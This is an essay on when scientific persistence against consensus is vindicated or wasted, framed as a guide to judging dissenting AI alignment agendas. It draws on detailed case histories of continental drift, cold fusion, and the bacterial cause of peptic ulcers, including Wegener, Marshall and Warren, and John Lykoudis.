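# Vindicated and wasted stubbornness in the history of science

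## What counts as vindicated or wasted persistence

Scientists sometimes work for years on an idea that most of their colleagues have rejected. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued early in the twentieth century that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea and accepted it only decades later, after his death. In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, inside palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Most of the groups that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and scientific opinion turned against "cold fusion" within months. Hundreds of researchers carried on, according to ITER's *Cold fusion*, a short account by the international project building a conventional fusion reactor. They have still not convinced most physicists.

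Wegener and the cold fusion researchers both persisted firmly, so firmness alone does not distinguish them. The philosopher Huw Price and his colleagues gave a rough idea of how likely a researcher is to be right, given only that the researcher persists against the field. In a grant application reprinted in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022), they wrote that history holds many shunned figures who turned out to be right, and "far more" fringe proposals that came to nothing, though this is an impression rather than a count.

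The question has a practical use in judging dissenting alignment agendas in artificial intelligence. An alignment agenda is a research programme on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is dissenting if most researchers in the field, including the safety teams of the large laboratories, either think it unpromising or do not pursue it. Nobody can yet decisively test a method meant for systems that do not exist, so people who judge such agendas look to historical precedents. Both sides can easily find them, such as Wegener for defenders and cold fusion for critics.

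### The terms

Six terms need fixed meanings.

- A *minority programme* is a line of research that most specialists in its field reject or decline to pursue. The theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was one in 1980, when essentially nobody except Barry Marshall and Robin Warren was working on it.
- *Persistence* means continuing a minority programme after the field has heard the case and turned it down. Cold fusion research in 1995 was persistence. In April 1989 it was not, because laboratories were still checking the claim.
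- *Vindication* is later acceptance by the field of a programme's central claim, on evidence that also convinces former opponents. Continental drift passes this test.
- A *wasted programme* used up careers or money without establishing its central claim, whatever its by-products. Edward Morley went on looking for the ether, the medium in which physicists once supposed light to travel, after his famous experiment with Albert Michelson had failed to find it. He greatly improved the design of such experiments and found no ether.
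- A *base rate* is the share of cases of a given kind that turn out a given way, which serves as a starting estimate for a new case. If specialists had rejected 100 programmes and later accepted five of them, the base rate of vindication would be 5 per cent.
- A *reference class* is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. Wegener belongs among the authors of rejected geological theories and also among outsiders who challenged a field they had not trained in, and the two sets may have different base rates.

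The condition about former opponents matters most in the definition of vindication, since believers in a programme seldom think it has failed. In *Gatekeeping*, a history of cold fusion, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) write that "on present indications" conventional science is on its way to taking notice. They say openly that they have a stake in the field. They may be right, but cold fusion does not count as vindicated for now, because the acceptance they forecast has not happened.

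A judgement that persistence was wasted is also provisional. Anyone judging on the day Wegener died would have called his persistence with continental drift wasted. Some programmes now considered failures may also be vindicated later, though a researcher could say this in defence of any failure.

### Four things that can be vindicated

"He was right" can refer to a scientist's central claim, proposed mechanism, general aim or reputation. Scientists are vindicated in some of these senses but not others more often than popular histories suggest.

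Geologists now accept Wegener's central claim that continents move, but they never accepted the forces he suggested as the cause. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, supplies a distinction that explains how this can happen. A theory explains things, while an "epistemic object" is an entity or phenomenon that investigators take to be part of reality, such as oxygen, phlogiston or drift itself. Some objects outlast the theories in which they first appeared, so evidence that the continents have moved can accumulate while every account of why they move is still wrong. Marshall and Warren's case is simpler, because their central claim was itself about a cause.

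The general aim is what the programme was for. Fleischmann and Pons wanted a cheap source of energy, and others might reach that goal by another route without making the 1989 experiment any sounder. Recent work on fusion in metals shows how easily the aim can be confused with the claim. *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (Feldman, 2026) reports on an experiment which suggests that the surroundings matter when deuterium nuclei fuse. Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* describes work of this kind in detail. Researchers packed deuterium into thin foils of palladium and titanium, fired a beam of deuterium ions at them and counted the fusions. At energies below 2.5 kiloelectronvolts, where theory predicts that fusion nearly stops, some foils showed rates about a quintillion times higher than those for deuterium outside a material.

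That number is striking, but it multiplies a rate close to zero, and a particle at 2.5 kiloelectronvolts carries roughly a hundred thousand times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. Fleischmann and Pons used no beam. They claimed that electrolysis alone yields usable heat, and the foil result does not bear on that claim. It does help the wider study of how solids affect nuclear reactions, and Messinger and colleagues suggest that people may come to see early cold fusion work as the stumbling start of that science. If they do, the wider aim will have succeeded better than the claim about heat. Historians can vindicate almost anybody if they redefine the original claim to match what later turned out to be true, so it is best to judge each programme by what its founders said at the time.

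A scientist's fame or disgrace is poor evidence about whether their claim was right. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015) that "even when contrarians win, they lose". In his account, sober insiders who promoted the same idea more politely get the credit, while the contrarian, who usually went too far on some point, is remembered as a crank who repeated a few true things. The public can also give a contrarian too much credit. The essay *the balto togo theory of scientific development* is named after two sled dogs in the relay that brought serum to Nome, Alaska. Balto became the public's hero, but breeders knew that Togo had done the hard part. The essay suggests that Wegener, the most prominent name in popular accounts of plate tectonics, may have been a Balto. Disgrace can also persist regardless of the evidence. Price describes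 a "reputation trap" around cold fusion, in which anyone who looks at the subject with an open mind risks sharing its bad reputation, so few people look and the reputation never changes.

### Believing a theory and working on it

When Marshall and Warren began, the evidence was against them. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) reports that in 1980 a large body of research supported the view that excess acid causes ulcers, treatments based on that view worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. A careful doctor would have favored the acid explanation, which raises the question of whether Marshall and Warren were irrational and merely lucky.

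Fleisher thinks not, relying on a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in the 1970s. To accept a theory is to treat it as true, which requires evidence. To pursue a theory is to sharpen it, draw out its consequences and test them, and a scientist can have good reason to do this without believing the theory. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) gives the example of John Dalton's atomic theory. For most of the nineteenth century, numerous chemists spent their working lives developing it while declining to accept it.

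Laudan proposed that scientists pursue the research tradition whose success at solving problems is growing fastest, as von Eckardt (1990) reports in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* before criticising the proposal. But a new programme has hardly any successes to measure. *What Should We Do in Science?* makes the same objection to any definition of pursuit-worthiness based on actual success, since little success is visible in a programme until somebody has developed it.

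Fleisher looks to other features, the plainest of which is testability. Most testable theories are false, so testability is hardly evidence of truth, but a test adds to what the field knows whatever the result. Another feature is neglect. Suppose, he says, that a reasonable observer in 1980 gave the bacterial theory a probability of 0.15. The field was putting nearly all its effort into a view with a probability of 0.85 and almost none into a serious alternative. This neglect was a reason to start work on the bacterial theory, but it was also evidence against it, because other competent people had considered the idea and chosen not to pursue it. An advocate who cites neglect only as a reason to pursue a programme is leaving out the evidence against it.

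This reasoning applies only to theories that are live options, since otherwise it would justify work on a flat Earth. For Fleisher, a live option is a theory that has some evidence in its favour, or one where the researcher can show a fault in the evidence against it. Marshall and Warren's theory met both conditions, because they had seen bacteria in stomach samples and the study that appeared to rule bacteria out had not used silver staining.

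Šešelja and colleagues distinguish what is worth pursuing for an individual from what is worth pursuing for a community. A community does well to have a few people work on unlikely ideas, even though each of those people will probably fail. A persistent researcher may therefore be right to carry on even if their certainty is unjustified.

### Bad bets and good bets that lost

Choosing a research programme resembles investing under uncertainty, because it means weighing the expected gain in knowledge against the likely cost. The philosophers Duerr and Fischer take this idea from Charles Sanders Peirce and build on it in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025). In the simplest version, a programme with probability *p* of success, value *V* if it succeeds, and cost *C* is worth starting when *pV* is greater than *C*.

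The outcome of a research programme, taken alone, is weak evidence about whether pursuing it was a good decision. A programme that costs 1 million dollars and has a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth 50 million has an expected return of 5 million, so it is a good bet even though it will probably fail. A funder who backs twenty independent programmes like this has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success and should expect eighteen failures. Those eighteen are wasted programmes as defined above, but the funder made no mistake. If the chance of success were only 1 per cent, the expected return would be half a million dollars, less than the cost, and the programme would be a bad bet. One such bet in a hundred would still pay off, and the person who made it may well be remembered as a visionary. Scientists cannot do these sums with real figures, and Duerr and Fischer do not expect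 them to; they treat the weighing as a matter of informed judgement.

Some projects are very likely to teach researchers something whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or excluded it. Google's re-examination of cold fusion, which began in 2015 and cost about $10 million according to ITER, was a little like this. Berlinguette and colleagues' *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reported no evidence of the effect, but it did report new findings about metals that hold large amounts of hydrogen. The researchers had called the work a risk worth taking, and the null result does not show that they were wrong.

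A good bet can become a bad one, however, as results come in. If the starting probability is Fleisher's 0.15, and a careful test would detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time and never give a false alarm, one negative result lowers the probability to about 0.03 and a second lowers it to below 0.01. If the test would detect a real effect only 20 per cent of the time, one negative result lowers the probability only to about 0.12. Much of the disagreement over whether a group should have stopped is about how likely the tests were to detect a real effect. Berlinguette and colleagues thought continued scepticism was justified, but they also doubted that anyone had yet properly created the conditions in which cold fusion is supposed to occur. Such an answer is sometimes correct, but it can be given after every failure, so it is useful only if its defenders can say which test would count against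 them.

### Whose rejection counts

"The scientific consensus" covers several groups who may believe different things at the same time. Alexander arranges them as a pyramid. The specialists who run the studies are at the top, followed by researchers in the wider discipline. The third level consists of the official bodies and administrators who write guidelines, edit journals and set curricula. Science journalists share the fourth level with practitioners such as doctors and teachers, and the general public is at the bottom.

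Alexander's main example is Gary Taubes, a journalist who wrote against the low-fat diet. By Alexander's reckoning some specialists already accepted the sounder parts of Taubes's case, other nutrition scientists had a vague idea of them, official guidelines barely reflected them, and most doctors and readers had never heard of them. To the public Taubes looked like a lone rebel. On those points he was closer to a messenger, and a messenger's success says nothing about the odds of those who defy the specialists. (His boldest claim, that low-carbohydrate diets could solve the obesity epidemic, has in Alexander's judgement not aged well.)

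For this reason the definition of a minority programme refers to specialists. This group has to include everyone with the skill to judge the programme's central claim. If only people who work on cold fusion counted as specialists, the specialists would accept it, so the group has to include nuclear physicists and electrochemists in general.

Official bodies can take a different view from that group. Messinger and colleagues recount that in 2004 the US Department of Energy asked eighteen reviewers about the evidence for nuclear reactions in solids at low energies, and a third of them were at least somewhat convinced. The department's agency for early-stage energy research later put about $10 million into eight projects. It said that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand, and that it wanted to find out whether there could be one. Officials therefore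 thought the question worth pursuing, but the funding does not show that they or the physicists had accepted that such reactions occur.

Specialists can also ignore an idea without having rejected it. When Alexander looked into the risks of advanced AI around 2007, he found almost no AI experts who worried about them, but also none who had considered the risks and dismissed them. Experts on autism, by contrast, had all examined whether vaccines cause it and concluded that they do not. Many more AI researchers later took an interest in the risks, and Alexander expected no such shift over vaccines. Anyone who estimates the odds for a neglected idea should compare it with other neglected ideas, not with those that specialists examined and refuted.

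## Continental drift: settled by evidence that others gathered

The idea that continents move first occurred to Wegener in 1910, when he looked at a world map and noticed that the Atlantic coasts seemed to fit together, but he dismissed it as improbable. In the autumn of 1911 he came by chance on a report about fossils which suggested that a land bridge had once joined Brazil to Africa. He began to read geology, and on 6 January 1912 he told the Geological Association in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single mass and since moved apart. Wegener tells this story in *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, which he first published in 1915 and revised three times.

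Others had suggested something similar before Wegener. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596, and the American geologist Frank Taylor published a version in 1910. Wegener went further by collecting evidence from several sciences and showing that the accepted explanations contradicted one another.

### Wegener's case and its rivals

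In 1912 many European geologists still believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. According to this contraction theory, mountains are wrinkles like those on a drying apple, and ocean basins are places where the crust has collapsed, so dry land can sink and become sea floor. The theory suited palaeontologists, who had found the same fossil species on continents thousands of kilometres apart and supposed that animals and plants had crossed on broad land bridges that later sank.

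Both ideas had run into physical problems. In the Alps, geologists had found huge sheets of rock stacked on top of one another. Wegener later estimated that the range, now about 150 kilometres wide, had once been a stretch of crust 600 to 1,200 kilometres wide, and cooling could not have shrunk the Earth enough to compress it that much. A shrinking globe should also wrinkle evenly all over, as an apple does, but mountains stand in narrow belts. Then physicists discovered that radioactive minerals give off heat, so nobody could be sure that the Earth was cooling at all.

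A land bridge made of continental rock could not have sunk into the ocean floor, just as an iceberg cannot sink in the sea. Gravity measurements showed that the ocean floor is made of denser rock than the continents, which stand high because they float in the denser material, a condition called isostasy. Wegener (1912), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente*, put the density of continental rock at about 2.8 times that of water and the density of the ocean floor at about 2.9 times. Most American geologists concluded that continents and oceans had always been where they are, which left the fossils unexplained.

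Wegener thought each side was right about its own evidence. The lands had been connected and had not sunk, so they must have moved sideways.

The matching coastlines were only a small part of his case. A belt of folded Carboniferous rock runs west through Europe and breaks off at the coasts of south-west Ireland and Brittany. Another belt of the same age breaks off across the Atlantic, in Nova Scotia and Newfoundland. If the link between them had sunk, the missing piece would have to be longer than all the parts geologists can still see.

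Wegener had an even stronger argument from ancient ice. In the Permian period, glaciers left scratched rock and rubble in South America, southern Africa, Australia and India. The German geologist Ernst Koken had tried to explain these traces by moving the South Pole while keeping the continents in their present places. Even with the pole in the middle of the Indian Ocean, the most favourable spot, ice would have reached within 30 to 33 degrees of the equator. The South American traces would have lain almost on the equator, and the North Pole would have been in Mexico, where nobody had found traces of Permian ice. When Wegener fitted the continents back together, the glaciated areas lay close together around the southern tip of Africa, where he could explain them with a single ice cap.

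Wegener asked his audience to treat drift as a working hypothesis until astronomers could measure it directly. He wrote that the time was not ripe to say what caused it, and that for the present it was best to attribute the movements to chance currents inside the Earth.

### The case against him

Wegener later proposed two forces to explain the drift, and these gave his critics their best target. One was the pull of the tides, and the other was an effect of the Earth's spin that nudges floating continents towards the equator. Both forces exist but are far too weak to push a continent through solid rock. John Joly, an Irish geologist who believed in drift, agreed that they were too weak. The historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that Joly thought such forces could act only during periods when radioactive heat had begun to melt the rock underneath.

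The movement itself was also hard to picture. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) compares Wegener's continents to icebreakers passing through a frozen ocean. The Pacific floor had to be stiff enough to crumple the front edge of South America into the Andes, yet weak enough to let the continent through. Wegener saw this difficulty in 1912 and supposed that the floor had partly resisted and partly given way.

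Wegener's direct measurements of drift were far too large. Observers had fixed the longitude of Sabine Island, off eastern Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Each time it came out farther from Europe, by about 950 metres over the 84 years, or 11 metres a year. Continents move 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year by modern measurements, according to Works in Progress. At that rate Greenland would have moved about 1 to 4 metres in 84 years, so nearly all of the 950 metres was error. Wegener knew that the method, which relied on observations of the Moon, was imprecise, and he asked for better measurements. But by 1929 he was writing of "recent precise evidence" for Greenland's movement.

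The same mistake distorted his dates. North America seemed to be moving away from Europe at 4 metres a year, which would open an ocean 3,500 kilometres wide in about a million years. At the actual rate of 2.5 centimetres a year, it takes 140 million years.

According to the physicist James Trefil, geologists at the time also objected that, with so many rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic, a few were bound to match by chance, and that Wegener had misidentified some of his rocks, including some supposed glacial debris. Trefil concludes that scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift". This is reasonable if it means Wegener's whole theory, with its forces and rates. But pursuing a theory doesn't require accepting it, and a geologist could reject the forces and still think the Permian ice worth a research programme. Reginald Daly of Harvard, the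 strongest American defender of drift, urged his colleagues to take up the question, but few did.

### New York, 1926, and the historians' dispute

An English translation of Wegener's third edition appeared in 1924, and American reactions were often fierce. The president of the American Philosophical Society called the theory "utter, damned rot", according to Discover's *Continental Drift*. On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed it at a meeting in New York, and the papers came out as *Theory of continental drift* (1928), by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis, Chamberlin and colleagues. The fourteen contributors included Wegener, Taylor and Joly as well as critics of the theory. The Dutch geologist van Waterschoot van der Gracht, who was sympathetic to drift, wrote both the opening paper and the closing remarks.

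Many historians treat the 1926 meeting as the point at which American geologists turned against drift, and some think the critics' arguments justified the rejection. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disputes both claims. He argues that Americans had discussed drift extensively before the meeting, and that the meeting mattered far less than the volume published two years later. He blames the final rejection on a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion, above all Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert, who published two coordinated articles in 1932.

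In a proposal that Oreskes dates to 1933, Willis and Schuchert replaced the broad land bridges with narrow isthmuses like Panama. They argued that these had risen between fixed continents, let plants and animals across, and then subsided. The only evidence for the isthmuses was the fossils they were supposed to explain, yet American geologists widely accepted them. This supports Newman better than any of the insults do, because geologists who had demanded a great deal of proof from Wegener accepted the isthmuses with very little.

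In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) argues that geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with American standards of how to do geology. She says the usual explanation, that drift had no mechanism, is false. Geologists debated several mechanisms, and many of them thought that the British geologist Arthur Holmes had found the right one.

One such standard was the method of multiple working hypotheses, in which an investigator keeps several explanations open and uses observations to choose among them. American readers thought Wegener had started with his answer and then looked for support.

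At a more technical level, drift conflicted with John Pratt's version of isostasy. Pratt held that the crust reaches the same depth everywhere and that mountains stand high because their rock is light, whereas George Airy held that they stand high because the crust beneath them is thick. American surveyors had assumed Pratt's version and used it to make very precise predictions across the United States. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, so accepting drift meant giving up a method that worked. Drift also conflicted with the rule that the present is a guide to the past. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossil animals, and if the arrangement of the continents could change the climate, a tropical latitude need not have had tropical animals.

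The best evidence for Oreskes's view is that American opposition did not soften after Holmes supplied a mechanism. This is not conclusive, because nobody could yet test Holmes's idea, and a critic might reasonably have wanted more than a possible cause. Even Daly thought in 1926 that geologists were justified in holding back until someone found the force behind drift. But a missing mechanism cannot explain why Americans were so much more hostile than Europeans and South Africans, who did not have one either. Works in Progress reports another explanation from the historian Henry Frankel, who argued that geologists mostly worked near home and trusted the rocks they knew, and that only some regions posed puzzles drift could solve.

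### Du Toit and Holmes keep the idea alive

Wegener died on the Greenland ice sheet in 1930. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, had already crossed the Atlantic to compare the rocks of South America with those he knew at home, and in 1927 he published a detailed account of the similarities. In 1937 he brought the geological evidence together in a book, *Our Wandering Continents*, which made little impression in North America at the time. According to Oreskes, plate tectonics has largely confirmed the evidence that du Toit and Wegener presented.

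To explain what moved the continents, Holmes argued that rock deep inside the Earth can be rigid when an earthquake wave passes through it and still flow under a steady push lasting millions of years. Wegener had made the same point with pitch, which shatters under a hammer but spreads under its own weight if left alone. Holmes reasoned that radioactive heat would make this deep rock circulate, rising beneath the mid-ocean ridges and sinking at the ocean deeps, and that the currents would drag the continents along. His explanation didn't need the feeble tidal and rotational forces. Geologists now accept such convection as the cause of plate motion, although Holmes applied it to the continents and not to plates that include the ocean floor.

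By the late 1930s, the supporters of drift had much of the right geological evidence and roughly the right mechanism, but the debate stalled for two decades.

### What settled it

The first new evidence came from magnetism in rocks. As lava cools, its iron minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and keep it. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. Averaged over thousands of years, its dip *I* depends on the latitude *λ* by the formula tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*. A lava flow whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees therefore solidified about 30 degrees from the equator, wherever it is today, and the compass direction in the rock shows which way the pole lay. Geophysicists can measure rocks of different ages from one continent and plot where the pole seemed to be at each date. The line through these points is called a polar wander path.

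In the 1950s two British groups, under Patrick Blackett at Imperial College and Keith Runcorn at Cambridge, found that rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Measurements from one continent cannot show whether the continent or the pole moved, and geophysicists at first favored the explanation that the pole had moved. But if the continents had stayed in place, rocks of the same age from every continent would point to the same pole. By the late 1950s, as Oreskes recounts, comparisons involving India and Australia indicated that the continents had moved.

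These results encouraged the American geologist Harry Hess to revive and modify Holmes's idea of convection currents. In a 1962 paper that he called "an essay in geopoetry", Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, moves away on both sides and eventually descends at the ocean trenches. The continents move with the floor, so they do not have to plough through it. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading.

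Meanwhile, the US Navy was paying for nearly 90 per cent of academic oceanography, according to Works in Progress. The Navy wanted magnetic landmarks that submarines could navigate by without surfacing or using sonar. Off the west coast of North America, Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff mapped long parallel stripes of rock with alternating magnetic directions. Other geophysicists had shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, swapping magnetic north and south.

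In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley realised that sea-floor spreading and magnetic reversals together would produce magnetic stripes on the sea floor, but journals rejected his letters on the idea. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, working independently in Britain, published it the same year. Lava at a ridge is magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field as it cools, so lava that erupts after a reversal is magnetised in the opposite direction. As the floor spreads, the stripes on one side of the ridge should therefore mirror those on the other. Their widths should also match the intervals between reversals, which geologists could date from lavas on land. People who believed in a fixed sea floor had no reason to expect either pattern.

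Geologists can also use the stripes to calculate how fast the sea floor spreads. Suppose that one stripe is 10 kilometres wide and that the reversals at its two edges happened 500,000 years apart. The floor on that side of the ridge moved 2 centimetres a year. If the other side moves equally fast, the ocean widens by 4 centimetres a year. If the next stripe took 300,000 years to form, it should be 6 kilometres wide, and researchers can check this from a ship.

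By 1966, American and British scientists had used the naval data to confirm the prediction. One of the most persuasive records was Eltanin-19, a magnetic profile whose two halves are nearly mirror images, recorded by the research ship *Eltanin* across the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica.

Earthquakes provided a separate test. Long faults cut across the mid-ocean ridges and, on a map, appear to have shifted one stretch of ridge sideways from the next. If they had, the rock on either side of the fault should slip in the direction of the shift. But if new seafloor is spreading from both stretches of ridge, the rock between them should slip the opposite way. The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out this difference, and the American seismologist Lynn Sykes found that the rock slipped in the direction expected from spreading. Pellegrini notes that governments had set up a network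 of the seismographs used for such work to monitor the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground.

In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and independently Jason Morgan, described the motions of the crust as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences. Nobody measured the movement of a continent directly until the 1980s, when astronomers timed the arrival of signals from quasars at widely separated telescopes. Geologists had thus accepted drift more than a decade before they had the measurement Wegener had asked them to wait for.

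### Did the evidence change people's minds?

Pellegrini doubts that evidence alone can explain the change. He divides geologists into fixists, who see the Earth as a stable structure that at most decays, and mobilists, who see constant change as natural. In his view, these two styles of thought competed for centuries, and the mobilists won by taking university posts and training the young. He cites a survey of American geologists in which acceptance of drift rose from 22 per cent before 1961 to about 87 per cent by 1977. Recent converts in the survey knew the new literature no better than the remaining opponents did. Some opponents never gave in. The eminent British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys still argued in 1970 that drift was physically impossible, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections.

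The survey is better evidence of how the new opinion spread than of why it arose. By Pellegrini's own account, the geologists who knew the modern evidence well had all accepted drift before 1970. The others may have trusted them, as scientists do with most results outside their speciality.

The arrival of young geologists also does not easily account for a rise from 22 to 87 per cent. If careers last forty years, a profession of constant size replaces two fifths of its members in sixteen years. If every newcomer had accepted drift and nobody else had changed their mind, acceptance would have reached about 53 per cent. It would have come closer to 87 per cent in a growing profession, but some former opponents must almost certainly have changed their minds. The magnetic evidence can also explain why the change came in the 1960s, whereas styles of thought that had existed for four centuries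 cannot.

### What the drifters contributed

Most of the people who gathered the deciding evidence were not trying to prove Wegener right. Blackett and Runcorn were studying the Earth's magnetic field, and the Navy wanted to navigate submarines. If every supporter of drift had given up in 1937, ships would still have mapped the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, and someone would probably have explained them.

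Persistence probably brought the acceptance of drift forward, though nobody can now estimate by how much. Works in Progress describes two nearly independent discoveries of plate tectonics, one by geologists who set out to find evidence for drift and one by geophysicists who came upon it by accident. This account seems to separate the two groups too sharply, since Hess took up an idea that Holmes had proposed some thirty years earlier. Du Toit's comparisons also meant that geologists already had a large body of evidence that fitted the new theory. Still, another twenty years of comparing rocks would probably not have settled the matter without the new instruments.

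S. Warren Carey, an Australian geologist, supported drift while most of his colleagues rejected it, and he too turned out to be right. He then decided that the continents had moved apart because the Earth was growing. Carey agreed that new sea floor forms at the ridges but denied that old floor descends at the trenches. If none descends, the Earth's surface must get larger. He also thought the continents fitted together better on a smaller globe.

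An expanding Earth is very hard to explain physically. The continents, with their submerged shelves, cover about two fifths of the Earth's surface. If they once covered all of it, the Earth's radius was √0.4, or about 63 per cent, of what it is now. With the same mass, surface gravity would have been two and a half times as strong. With the same average density, the Earth would have had only a quarter of its present mass, and geologists know of no process that could have added the other three quarters. Earthquakes deep beneath the ocean trenches also trace slabs of old sea floor sinking into the mantle.

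Carey argued until his death that the Earth was expanding. He had been right about continental drift when most geologists were wrong, but anyone who believed him about expansion for that reason was misled.

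## The bacterial cause of ulcers: settled by trials the dissenters could run

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum, the stretch of gut just below it. In the twentieth century perhaps 10 per cent of people in developed countries had them, and about a tenth of those had surgery, according to Absolutely Maybe, a blog about medical evidence. Doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing stomach acid. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium in the 1980s, they revived an idea that other doctors had tried and dropped decades earlier.

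### The older bacterial hypothesis

Microscopists found bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but they could not tell which, if any, did harm. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes the first attempts to identify a bacterial cause. Early in the twentieth century, the researcher Turck blamed a common gut bacterium. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought reached the stomach through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Other researchers failed to reproduce either result. Rosenow's remedy, cutting out every source of infection, was dangerous and practically impossible, and critics had rejected his theory by 1940.

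The acid hypothesis had better support. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced an operation that cut the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. This operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress or an "ulcer personality", especially after stomach complaints spread among troops in the Second World War.

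In the usual history, the decisive event was a 1954 study that found no bacteria because it did not use a silver stain. Its author, Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, had examined the stomach lining of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. The researchers Freedberg and Barron had stressed the need for a silver stain in a 1940 paper that Palmer himself cited. The review *Helicobacter pylori Infection* (2023) still says that enthusiasm for research on stomach bacteria declined because of Palmer's study.

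Radomski and colleagues checked this history against what researchers were publishing before Palmer. They searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer, and found 162 usable papers. They used software to find every word containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (for spirochetes, a group of spiral bacteria) and read each one in context. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of the four discussed them in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the 162. Radomski and colleagues conclude that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before 1954.

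A second, broader search gave a similar result. In the decade before Palmer's paper, 10 of 2,579 articles on peptic ulcer contained a word beginning with "bacter", and in the following decade 13 of 3,251 did. Both shares are about 0.4 per cent, so there was hardly any interest for Palmer's paper to reduce. However, the search covered only articles in English, most of them American, and because it starts in 1943, it cannot show whether the hypothesis had faded slowly or had never been popular.

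Philosophers who model communication among scientists had used Palmer's study as a standard example of a misleading result that spread so widely that a whole field gave up a correct idea. Radomski and colleagues doubt that this happened, and add that a widely read study also has more readers who might notice its faults.

Šešelja and Straßer argued in 2014 that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. For each major objection, they identified a reply that was available at the time, such as Freedberg and Barron's point about stains. If they are right, the field's failure was worse than the Palmer story suggests, because researchers stopped working on a plausible hypothesis before anyone had tested it properly.

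It is less clear how far such work would have got. Warren explains in his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005), that pathologists rarely saw well-preserved stomach lining before 1970, because surgeons clamped a removed stomach at both ends and the lining broke down before the preservative reached it. Growing the bacteria was harder still. In *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, published by Science-Based Medicine, the physician Kimball Atwood dates the first successful culture of any related species, from mice, to 1968. A researcher in the 1950s could probably have seen the bacteria but not grown them. However, doctors could have tried antibiotics on ulcer patients without seeing or growing the bacteria, and one doctor did try them.

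### John Lykoudis and the trial that nobody ran

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in the Greek town of Missolonghi, took antibiotics for a bleeding ulcer in 1958 and recovered. He decided that ulcers were infectious and developed a pill, Elgaco, that contained three antibiotics and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results.

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected Lykoudis's paper in 1966, drug companies turned him down, and the Greek regulator repeatedly refused to approve the pill. In 1968 the disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine and advertising his method. Prosecutors also brought a case against him. He died in 1980, a few years before other doctors began to accept his main idea. Rigas, Feretis and Papavassiliou (1999), in *John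 Lykoudis*, called him an unappreciated discoverer of the cause and treatment of ulcers.

Elgaco may well have worked. Lykoudis's biographers point out that doctors now cure ulcers with antibiotics, and that many of his patients testified to quick recoveries, some of them confirmed by X-ray. But no one could make the first argument in the 1960s, and patients can also testify to remedies that don't work. Lykoudis left notes on thousands of cases but did not record how each one turned out.

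In August 1967 he proposed a proper test, asking the Greek minister of health to have professors at a state hospital treat 100 ulcer patients, 50 with the usual methods and 50 with Elgaco. He wrote that he could understand their refusal to approve the pill, but not "their refusal to test it". The trial would have been large enough to detect a big effect. If 80 per cent of patients had relapsed within a year on the usual treatment and 40 per cent on Elgaco, there would have been 40 relapses against 20, a gap that would arise by chance about once in ten thousand trials.

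The surgeon David Gorski thinks the refusal made sense at the time. In Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited*, he notes that doctors then diagnosed ulcers from symptoms and from X-rays that could miss all but severe cases, so even a careful trial would have given unclear results. Antibiotics can also act on the body in ways unrelated to bacteria; erythromycin, for instance, speeds up movement in the gut. These are good reasons to doubt that a successful trial would have proved infection, but weaker reasons to refuse to run one, because patients would have benefited from an effective pill whatever the explanation.

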